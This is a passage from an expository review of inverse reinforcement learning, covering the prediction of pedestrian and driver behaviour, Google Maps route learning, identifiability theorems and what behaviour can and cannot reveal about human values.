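Other models do not assume a single fixed goal. The model in *Intent-Aware Long-Term Prediction of Pedestrian Motion*, by Karasev, Ayvaci and colleagues, allows a pedestrian's hidden goal to change during the walk and includes the effect of traffic lights.

### Rewards learned from walkers

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) used the method to help a robot move around people without getting in their way. They learned costs for features of the surroundings rather than for particular places, so the forecasts could still apply after the surroundings changed. The pedestrian data covered weeks of indoor movement, according to Ziebart's doctoral thesis. The robot used the forecasts to balance its travel time against the disruption it caused, and the team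 reported that this measurably improved the robot's planning.

*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to video. The 92 videos, from two outdoor scenes, showed people walking to a car, away from a car or through the scene. Software labeled surroundings such as grass, pavement, sidewalk and buildings, and the model learned how strongly each affected people's paths. For instance, it learned that people preferred the sidewalk to a shorter diagonal across a parking lot.

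Given the start and the destination, the model typically assigned a probability of about 20% to each step a person took, compared with 14% for a model that looked only one step ahead, 12% for a model based on how often people had made each move at each spot, and 11% for random guessing. Kitani and colleagues did not include a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, so the results don't show whether the learned reward would have predicted better than that.

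In a separate test, the model also had to infer the destination. For most activities, its error fell little after it had seen about 30% of the walk. Kitani and colleagues conclude that a third of a walk is enough to forecast the rest. But the error could also level off while the model still gave substantial probability to more than one destination. The task was also easier because, when someone was walking to a car, the model's list of possible destinations contained only points around the cars.

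The learned weights worked in a new scene. A model trained on the first scene had an average error of 7.5 pixels on the second, compared with 9.0 for a model trained on the second scene itself. Kitani and colleagues attribute this to the first scene having more training examples. On the first scene, the model trained on the second did only slightly worse than the one trained on the first, with an error of 10.4 pixels compared with 9.9.

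Shen and colleagues tested how well their model transfers between three intersections in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The model used 2.5 seconds of each pedestrian's movement to predict the next five seconds. They compared it with a method that learns typical movements at one intersection and cannot be applied to another. The table gives average errors in meters.

| Tested at | Reward from A | Reward from B | Reward from C | Typical movements learned on site |
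|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection A | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| Intersection B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Intersection C | 1.70 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 3.60 |

Rewards learned at another intersection beat the on-site method in five of six cases. The reward learned at B did best at A and C as well as at B. Shen and colleagues suggest that pedestrians at B kept more strictly to sidewalks and crosswalks, which made their preferences easier to learn.

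Some of the knowledge of streets that transferred came from the researchers themselves. They picked the possible destinations at each intersection by hand, fixed the penalty for walking into obstacles, and required the model to assign a crosswalk at least as much reward as the road beside it. The test sets were also small, with 20 to 32 walks each.

### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2024) at Google applied IRL on a much larger scale in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They trained a reward function on 110 million trips, using a road network with about 200 million states. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called this the largest published real-world application of IRL they knew of. Earlier projects cited in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) had used IRL with neural networks to plan food deliveries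 and recommend routes to ride-hailing drivers.

Barnes and colleagues had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A policy for driving to the airport doesn't work for driving to the hospital, so they would need a separate policy for every destination, whereas the same reward function works for all of them. Google can calculate the reward of each road segment once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request.

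The reported improvement in route quality was 16% to 24%, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. These percentages are relative to a system that chose the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about seven percentage points. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and comes from a smaller test region because worldwide data were not available.

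Tests in nine metropolitan areas show where the improvement for drivers came from:

| Reward function | Weights in the worldwide version | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | None learned | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | None learned | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
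| Neural network and one weight per segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

Learning from general features such as distance, speed limit and road type raised the score by 3.6 points over the hand-set penalties. Adding a separate weight for each road segment raised it by another four points. Each of these weights applies to only one segment, so they cannot transfer to roads outside the training data.

The largest of these weights often corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large bonus for it. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where flexible posts blocked the way, and the model learned a large penalty for it. These weights improved the directions without describing anything drivers like or dislike.

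Barnes and colleagues also developed a faster learning method. It considers all possible paths for the first few road segments and then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. Ten segments gave the most accurate routes, and the researchers suggest that people may plan in a similar way. But the scores are weak evidence for this, because three methods with different assumptions about how drivers choose scored almost the same. With the same reward function, the new method matched 50.3% of routes, the original maximum-entropy method 50.1% and the turn-by-turn method 49.9%.

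A model can also be good at finding the best route but bad at estimating how likely each route is. With the new method, the version with only one weight per segment matched more routes than the neural network, but its average log penalty was 26.7, compared with 3.6 for the network, because it gave extremely low probabilities to many routes that people drove. This matters little for an app that recommends a single route, but the rule for inferring destinations depends on those probabilities.

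All the trips came from people using the app's turn-by-turn navigation. When people follow the directions, their routes reflect both their own preferences and what Google Maps already recommended. The match rate doesn't distinguish the two, so a system could score well by learning to reproduce the earlier recommendations.

### When the other person responds

The methods described so far assume that a traveler chooses a path through surroundings that don't react. But a pedestrian and a driver each choose partly by predicting what the other will do. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell pointed out in 2011 that a person in this position can't simply maximize their own reward, because the outcome depends on what others do.

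Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) proposed a way to infer both people's rewards together in *Diversity in Action*. The value to person *i* of taking action *a*ᵢ in situation *s* is an average over what the other person, *j*, might do at the same moment:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ πⱼ(aⱼ | s) × [rᵢ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) + Vᵢ(s′)]

Here *s*′ is the situation that results from both actions, and *V*ᵢ is the value of continuing from it. The sum becomes an integral when movements are continuous. Each person's policy depends on the other's, so the method solves for both policies, then adjusts both reward functions to make the two observed paths as probable as possible.

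Muench and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated walks by two people heading for the same place. Each person's reward had three weights: one for being near the goal, one for avoiding large movements, and one for coordinating with the other person. The method recovered all of them correctly. They then tried a standard method that treats the other person as a moving obstacle on a fixed path. It produced these estimates for one of the walkers:

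| | True weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Being near the goal | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding large movements | 1.50 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Coordinating with the other person | 2.50 | 1.95 |

The weight on the goal fell by 38% and the weight on coordination by 22%, so the estimates exaggerate how much this person cares about coordinating compared with reaching the goal. If all three weights had shrunk by the same fraction, the estimates would describe a person with the same priorities who behaved more erratically. Repeating the procedure with new simulated walks gave nearly the same estimates, as expected when the error comes from the model and not from too little data.

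This experiment favors the joint method, because the simulated people behaved exactly as that method assumes. When Muench and colleagues instead simulated two people who coordinated perfectly, as if one brain controlled both, the joint method estimated every weight at about half its true value. They left tests on real traffic for later work.

They also simulated a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with a car waiting. A pedestrian who valued the driver's progress as well as their own sped up at the start to clear the way, which might look like being in a hurry. Under a model with no term for the driver's interests, the extra speed would have to come from something else, such as a dislike of spending time on the road, and those interests would get no weight even though they may matter a great deal to the pedestrian.

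### Summaries of choices and statements of preference

A learned reward function can summarize what people chose or describe what they care about, and the difference matters when circumstances change. If the owner of the Nottingham road started closing the gate, the learned bonus would keep sending drivers to that road until the model had new data. A weight on travel time would still be useful if someone corrected the map.

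Even a weight on a general feature may stand for something else. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model learned a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which made routes with many short roads less attractive. The penalty may reflect drivers' dislike of delays at intersections, which are more common on such routes. Drivers presumably don't care how many segments a mapmaker has divided a road into. If so, the penalty would be a good substitute for those delays in Pittsburgh but would work poorly on a map that divides its roads differently.

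If a reward function predicts behavior well in new places, that is some evidence that it captures more than local habits. The weights learned by Kitani and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues passed this test on a small scale, and a preference for sidewalks over roads is plausible in any city. Barnes and colleagues found that their models were less accurate outside their training regions. They take this as a sign that preferences differ between regions, but differences in how maps record roads could also explain it.

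Economists depend on the stronger interpretation when they use estimated preferences to predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated lower taxes on new cars with higher taxes on fuel. In the simulations, most citizens were better off, tax revenue rose and carbon dioxide emissions fell. A summary of past purchases could not support such a prediction. Testing the estimated preferences would still require comparing the simulation's predictions with what people bought after the tax had changed.

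Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences, even after much work to remove noisy and poor routes from the data. This may not matter much for an app that gives directions, because drivers can ignore a suggested route they dislike. However, a driver who follows a bad suggestion supplies another example of someone apparently choosing that route.

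## How far behavior determines a reward function

Google's system could not distinguish roads that drivers liked from roads that were mapped incorrectly. Some uncertainty of this kind would remain no matter how many trips it learned from. Since 2000, researchers have worked out how much uncertainty remains if people always take a best action, if they only tend to, and if nobody knows how they choose.

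In the mathematics, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. Most of the theorems assume that the observer knows perfectly the agent's policy and what each action leads to, so any remaining uncertainty is not due to a lack of data.

### People who always take a best action

Ng and Russell (2000) introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions would make an observed policy the best possible. In the simplest version, the reward R depends only on the situation.

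Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under the policy, and let P_a be the same table for someone who always takes action *a*. The value V of following the policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next, V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is a best one if switching to another action for one step never leads anywhere better, which means that P_πV is at least P_aV. Together these give the condition

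(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action *a*

Suppose a person at the kerb always crosses and then always stays on the far side, although they could come back. For these two places, the condition reduces to R(far side) ≥ R(kerb). Even perfect footage would show only that the far side is no worse for this person than the kerb, not whether they slightly prefer it or are desperate to get there.

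A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition. If a pedestrian doesn't care where they are, no action is better than any other, so zero reward fits any behavior. For the same reason, it can't predict whether the pedestrian will cross or stay at the kerb.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find it quickly because the condition is linear in R. But this choice is a convention and has no support in the data. Without a further penalty on large rewards, it would make the far side as attractive as the permitted range allows, even if the person only slightly prefers it.

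### People who only tend to choose better actions

People who choose inconsistently reveal more about their reward function than people who always make the same choice. If someone crosses 73% of the time, the softmax model converts those odds into a difference in value between crossing and waiting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown about the reward function when choices vary in this way. Their agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which is a bonus for variety. This gives the softmax formula with β = 1/λ.

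They proved that an observer can pick any function *v* that assigns a number to each situation, and that

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

is then a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. Here *s*′ is the next situation, and E is the average over where the action may lead.

To see why, we can move the last term to the left. The total value of an action, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], then equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The softmax formula divides this by λ and takes the exponential, which gives π(a | s) times exp(v(s)/λ). The second factor is the same for every action, so it cancels and leaves the observed policy. Cao and colleagues complete the proof by showing that *v* is the only possible value function for this reward.

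Counting the unknowns leads to the same answer. With 100 situations and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of *v* for each situation.

The table applies the formula to a person who crosses 73% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Anyone who reaches the far side stays there.

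| | Enjoys the walk | Wants to be across |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being at the kerb | 0 | 0 |
| Value of being on the far side | 0 | 5 |
| Reward for crossing | −0.31 | −4.81 |
| Reward for waiting | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Reward for each step spent on the far side | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of crossing | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of stepping out after a fence goes up | 73% | 3% |

The person who enjoys the walk gains nothing from being on the far side, while the person who wants to be across dislikes the walk and puts up with it to get there. Nobody could tell them apart on this street. In the last row, the city has put a fence along the middle of the road, so anyone who steps out ends up back at the kerb. The person who enjoys the walk still steps out as often as before, but the person who wants to be across almost never does.

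These predictions differ because the table attaches the reward to the act of crossing. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem about rewards that also depend on where the action leads. Adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to such a reward, for any function Υ, is called potential shaping and leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. The additions cancel over a whole journey, apart from a term that depends only on the starting point. If the extra penalty of 4.5 in the right-hand column applied only to crossings that reached the far side, the fence would remove the penalty along with the benefit, and that person would still step out 73% of the time.

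### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Both results assume that the observer knows how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

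Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function. Someone who relies on it to act in the person's interest could do very badly, because whatever they do, there is a reward function under which they lose at least half as much as anyone could lose in the worst case.

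One might reply that such a planner is absurd and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
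- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits the behavior. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and a little more code turns π into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair.

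A similar step reverses any explanation by replacing R with −R and the planner with one that changes the sign of the rewards before it plans. Someone who is good at avoiding being hit by a car would then be described as wanting to be hit but being very bad at achieving it. The reversed explanation predicts the same behavior, and its program is hardly any longer.

The argument depends on the programming language. If a language represented the true pair by a single symbol, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as changing a sign take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

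Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would accept is far more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less when they buy wine. If they are wrong about this, a preference for simplicity might not rule out the sensible explanation. But the reversed version of that explanation would still be about as simple, so the reversal is harder to answer than the claim about complexity.

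People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. For example, people might assume that pedestrians don't want cars to hit them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few such assumptions, data would determine the rest.

Some researchers have tried to learn the planner as well as the reward. One way is to observe people in tasks with known rewards, which provides information that ordinary behavior lacks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility results concern learning planner and reward together from a single stream of behavior. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned them in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties.

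### Two walkers with the same odds

Ordinary differences in belief cause the same problem. Suppose that the log-odds of crossing, meaning the logarithm of the chance of crossing divided by the chance of waiting, are

0.2 × seconds saved − harm weight × perceived risk

Ana and Ben would each save 10 seconds by crossing. Ben minds being hit ten times as much as Ana does, but his estimate of the chance of being hit is a tenth of hers.

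| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harm weight | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Perceived risk of being hit | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Log-odds of crossing | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Chance of crossing | 73% | 73% |
| Log-odds once both learn that the risk is 0.001 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Chance of crossing once both learn this | 73% | 0.03% |

Behavior reveals only the product of harm weight and perceived risk, which is 1 for both of them. Changing the time saved would not tell them apart, since each would cross half the time if crossing saved only five seconds. Observing them on busier or quieter roads would not help either if Ben always underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

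In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Ben's mistake is part of his planner. The virtual-reality study of crossing decisions had a similar difficulty, because the effects of poor eyesight and a dislike of looming cars could partly offset each other. An interviewer could tell Ana and Ben apart by asking how many crossings in 10,000 end in a collision, since Ana would answer ten and Ben would answer one.

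### More environments, more people and chosen tasks

Watching people in different places reduces the ambiguity about their reward function if they know their surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square X. The route happens to pass through a square Y. The agent may care only about X, or it may also like Y and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. After the experimenter moves some walls, the agent goes to Y when X is at least 11 steps away and Y is at most four. This shows that it values Y and gives some idea of how much.

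Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine a reward function, up to an added constant, from behavior in two environments if the agents share that reward function and their surroundings or discount factors differ sufficiently. The fence in the crossing example provides this kind of evidence, because people who enjoy the walk and people who want to reach the other side respond to it differently.

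Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but both must lead to the same rewards, so

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

With 100 situations and four actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values. The rewards can be identified up to a constant exactly when the equations leave only one degree of freedom. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the rewards from two agents, one that moved at random 40% of the time and one that did so 20% of the time.

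People's behavior, in however many environments we observe it, doesn't reveal how they feel about things that change independently of everything else, including what people do. Suppose a traffic light runs on a fixed timer and a pedestrian hates the sight of a red light, apart from the delay. The light turns red whatever the pedestrian does, so this dislike lowers the value of every action equally and never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward function is not identifiable whenever the environment contains a variable of this kind.

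It may be possible to predict what people will do even when their behavior doesn't determine a single reward function. Rolland and colleagues added wind to a simulated grid and observed four agents, each under a different wind pattern. The rewards remained ambiguous, but every reward function that fitted all four agents also led to the best policy under other wind patterns.

Assumptions about the form of the reward function also help to identify it. In Rolland and colleagues' simulation of firms deciding how much to invest, observing one firm in more volatile conditions and another in less volatile ones left the rewards ambiguous. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the same two environments determined the weights exactly. This works only if the list of features is right, and researchers studying pedestrians seldom know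 whether theirs is.

An experimenter who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them to determine a reward function. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst situations by having the agent choose between pairs. They then let it choose between staying in some other situation and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst one, with known odds. If the agent takes the gamble, they worsen the odds, and if it doesn't, they improve them. Each round halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds place a situation's value to within about a thousandth of the full range, and they can test all the situations at once.

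Gambles like these would distinguish Ana from Ben if both believed the stated chances. But nobody can ethically offer people real chances of being hit by a car, and a collision in virtual reality doesn't hurt.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that can't choose its tasks. A person has lasting concerns, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known goal, such as parking the car. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates what to do, and the learner discards the reward functions that the demonstration rules out.

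If *d* unknown weights describe the person's concerns and each lies between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 100 mistakes for three weights and about 1,060 for ten. It holds even if an opponent picks the tasks, so a typical learner might do much better. But it doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the right weights. If every task were the same, the learner could copy the first demonstration forever without making another mistake or learning anything more about the person.

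### Harmless and harmful errors in the behavioral model

All these methods require the observer to be right about how people choose. Ben doesn't know the true risk, so a researcher who assumes he does will infer the wrong weight for how much he minds being hit, however many roads the data covers. If he did know the risk, his behavior in a few well-chosen environments would reveal that weight.

Skalse and Abate ask which errors of this kind an observer can tolerate. They compare two reward functions by how each ranks all possible policies. If the rankings are the same, an observer can use either function to choose between policies. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for a behavioral model to lead to sound conclusions about people who don't quite fit it.

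A deviation from the softmax model is harmless if people act as the model predicts for a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as their own. If the two rankings differ only slightly, the error is small.

Suppose a researcher assumes that β = 1, but a pedestrian has β = 2. Since only the product of β and the rewards affects choices, the researcher will estimate every reward at twice its true size. This mistake is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of the options. Ben, however, acts like a well-informed person with a harm weight of 1,000. At the true risk of 0.001, that person is better off crossing, while Ben is much better off waiting. A researcher who assumes that Ben knows the risk will predict his crossings perfectly but rank his options in the wrong order.

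A wrong assumption about a pedestrian's patience can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose that crossing takes 2 units of effort now and brings a benefit 10 steps later, and that a pedestrian crosses 73% of the time. The discounted benefit must then be worth 3 units. If the pedestrian's discount factor is 0.9, the undiscounted benefit is 3 / 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 8.6. A researcher who assumes a factor of 0.99 will estimate 3.3. Each estimate, paired with its discount factor, fits the observed crossings equally well. But if the benefit came immediately, the pedestrian would cross 99.9% of the time, while the researcher would predict 79%.

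Most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor, but Skalse and Abate cite many behavioral studies in which people discount hyperbolically, so their impatience depends on how far away a reward is. Psychology can improve models of behavior, but Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect a model with no errors. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioral models led to large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate models reduced those errors. According to Freedman and colleagues (2020), whom they also cite, a wrong assumption about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic.

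### Predicting an agent in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's actions in a new environment may be impossible to predict even if an observer already knows what the agent wants. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that fits its assumptions. The agent maximizes a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment, but the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks those effects come about.

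Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. The system then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level.

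Bellot and colleagues describe two beliefs that fit the familiar data perfectly. Under the first, A would now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, so the system would choose A. Under the second, A would work for 40% and B for 80%, so it would choose B. The beliefs differ only about patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the system has never seen such patients.

They also derive a test for when an observer can rule a decision out. In this simple case, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose B only if

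P(pressure at that level and A works) + P(pressure at that level and B fails) > 1

where both probabilities come from the familiar environment. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had this blood pressure, and that A worked for 80% of them and B for 30%. The sum would be 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, and the observer could rule out B. With the same success rates but only 40% of patients at that level, it would again be 0.6. The more often the new condition already occurred in the familiar environment, the more the observer can predict.

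Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues proved that if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision, whatever the data look like.

They also weakened their assumptions. The familiar data limit the difference between the success rates that the system expects from A and from B to a range of −0.4 to 0.8. If the system's beliefs about familiar patients can be slightly wrong, the range widens to −0.55 to 0.88. If the system pursues something related to the patients' health but not identical to it, the data can still rule out some values, as long as the observer knows how closely the two are related. Without that knowledge, the range is −1 to 1, which rules out nothing.

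These limits allow for every belief that fits the data, however strange. An observer who knows something about how blood pressure affects the disease can rule out some of those beliefs and make firmer predictions. For pedestrians, common sense rules out many of them. Most people who see a fence in the middle of the road understand they can't walk through it, even if they have never tried to cross there.

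Ben, however, doesn't meet even the original assumptions, because he is wrong about the risk on a familiar road. To predict what he will do after someone corrects him, an observer must know both what he believed before and how much he minds being hit.

### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that someone who only wants to find the best policy can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The table covers only predictions of behavior.

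| What remains unknown | Does it affect predictions in familiar situations? | Does it affect predictions in new situations? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone who seems to choose the best action is really indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the reward comes from an action or from where it leads | No | Yes, if the action leads somewhere else |
| Whether someone takes a risk because they mind it little or underestimate it | No | Yes, if they learn the true risk |
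| How someone feels about things they can't influence | No | Yes, if they gain some influence |
| How the reward is spread over time by potential shaping | No | No, if the discount factor stays the same |
| The units of reward, or a constant added everywhere | No | No |
| Whether both the planner and the reward have the opposite sign | No | No |

Adding a constant to the reward leaves behavior unchanged only if the constant applies to every moment, including those after a journey ends. A bonus for each second spent walking, with nothing after arrival, would give people a reason to take a longer route. Changing the reward's units also leaves behavior unchanged only if λ changes in proportion.

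The reversed planner and reward are a special case because they predict the same behavior as the original pair in every situation. No experiment on behavior could reveal the mistake of accepting them, but it would matter to anyone trying to help. Someone who accepted the reversed pair would push the pedestrian in front of a speeding car instead of holding them back.

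## From road users' intentions to human values

The mathematics shows what behavior can't reveal in principle, but not how much this matters in practice. Traffic offers some evidence, because road users have to guess what others want every day. The record suggests an argument about value learning:

1. Traffic is a favorable setting for inferring what people want. Road users have few options, follow shared rules and usually make their next move within seconds.
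2. Even there, observers often recognize intentions late, rely on context such as a bus stop or a red light, and do worse in unfamiliar places.
3. Values are further from behavior than intentions are. An intention can lead straight to an action, while a value affects it only through goals, beliefs and plans.
4. So nobody should expect to settle what people value just by watching them.

This is an argument by analogy, and one can challenge each of its premises.

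### More evidence, better models and steadier values

Goals are easier to infer in traffic in some ways and harder in others. A driver sees a stranger for a few seconds and can't talk to them, while a system that learns someone's values might have years of their behavior and everything they have written. Having few options can also make inference harder. Someone at the kerb can only cross or wait, so people with very different values often do the same thing. A person's choice among hundreds of jobs may reveal more about their values than many decisions about crossing the road.

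Whether more evidence would help depends on why the inference fails. Even years of footage would not distinguish someone who doesn't mind a risk from someone who always underestimates it. A conversation might, but the observer would then be relying on more than watching.

The poor results in traffic may also reflect weak models. Most crossing predictors used half a second of video and were trained on data from a few cities. Models trained on more varied streets could do better in new places, so the failure to generalize may be temporary. Late recognition is harder to overcome, because no model can distinguish a cyclist about to turn from one riding in exactly the same way who will go straight on.

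Values have one advantage over intentions, which is that they usually last longer. Suppose an observer considers two accounts of someone's values equally likely, and each day's behavior is 10% more likely under the true account. After one day, the probability of the true account is only 52%. After 30 days it is

1.1³⁰ / (1.1³⁰ + 1) ≈ 95%

and after 100 days it is over 99.99%. An intention to cross the road would be gone long before then. This is a serious objection to the claim that values must be harder to infer. But the evidence builds up only if the two accounts predict different behavior. If they predict the same behavior, the probability stays at 50% forever, and if the observer is wrong about how people choose, it can rise just as steadily for the wrong account.

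Some values may be impossible to infer from behavior, no matter how long they last. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can't tell from an AI system's behavior alone whether it considers its decisions fair or harmful. Judging harm plausibly requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which behavior doesn't show.

### Simulated agents with assigned values

Researchers seldom know what a person values, so they can't easily check their inferences. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by simulating agents and assigning their values. A language model, Llama 3.1-8B, played characters exploring a text-based dungeon. Its instructions gave each character one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with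 lawful, neutral or chaotic.

Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to infer each character's profile from a record of its behavior. The networks identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses, but the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They recovered 1.95 of the 2.00 bits of information needed to specify a motivation, but 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed for a belief system.

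Starace and Soule attribute the difference to the number of reasons that can lead to the same act. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep good and evil in balance. Betrayal and theft have fewer explanations, and the networks did best on "chaotic evil" characters (59%) and worst on "lawful neutral" ones (23%). Adding more moral dilemmas to the dungeon and recording the characters' questions raised the accuracy of one type of network only from 19% to 23%.

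The same networks were less accurate when other language models played the characters, identifying 59% to 64% of motivations and 11% to 22% of belief systems. With one of these models, the networks labeled 99% of the games "lawful good". The drop shows that the networks had learned how one model played, much as crossing predictors learn the habits of road users in one city. It doesn't show that the new characters' motivations were harder to infer, because Starace and Soule did not retrain the networks for the new models.

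The labels are also doubtful, because the language model was instructed to act on each character's belief system but did not always do so. In one example, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. Starace and Soule acknowledge that such protective behavior is common in their data and probably comes from the language model's safety training. If evil characters often behave well, part of the low accuracy comes from behavior that doesn't reflect the label, which better inference could not fix.

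The study supports the third premise for some values but not for others. The networks easily recognized a preference for safety over speed, which is also a value, because it affected many choices in a dungeon designed to test it. They had trouble recognizing the moral reasons behind an act. People may show a similar pattern, but their values don't come from a list of nine, and they haven't been instructed to stay consistent.

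### Russell and Christiano on learning from behavior

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL with Andrew Ng, has made the best-known case for basing AI on what people's behavior reveals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. Behavior is needed because people may not be able to put their values into words. A programmer who tries to write them down will leave something out, and a powerful machine may then pursue the incomplete version.

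Russell's case doesn't require a machine to finish learning what people want. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview with Russell in the fall of 2026, he said a machine that knows exactly what people want is unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. The headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, about the same interview, could suggest that he had changed his mind, but both remarks fit a design in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want.

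In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a difficulty that remains even with unlimited data. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

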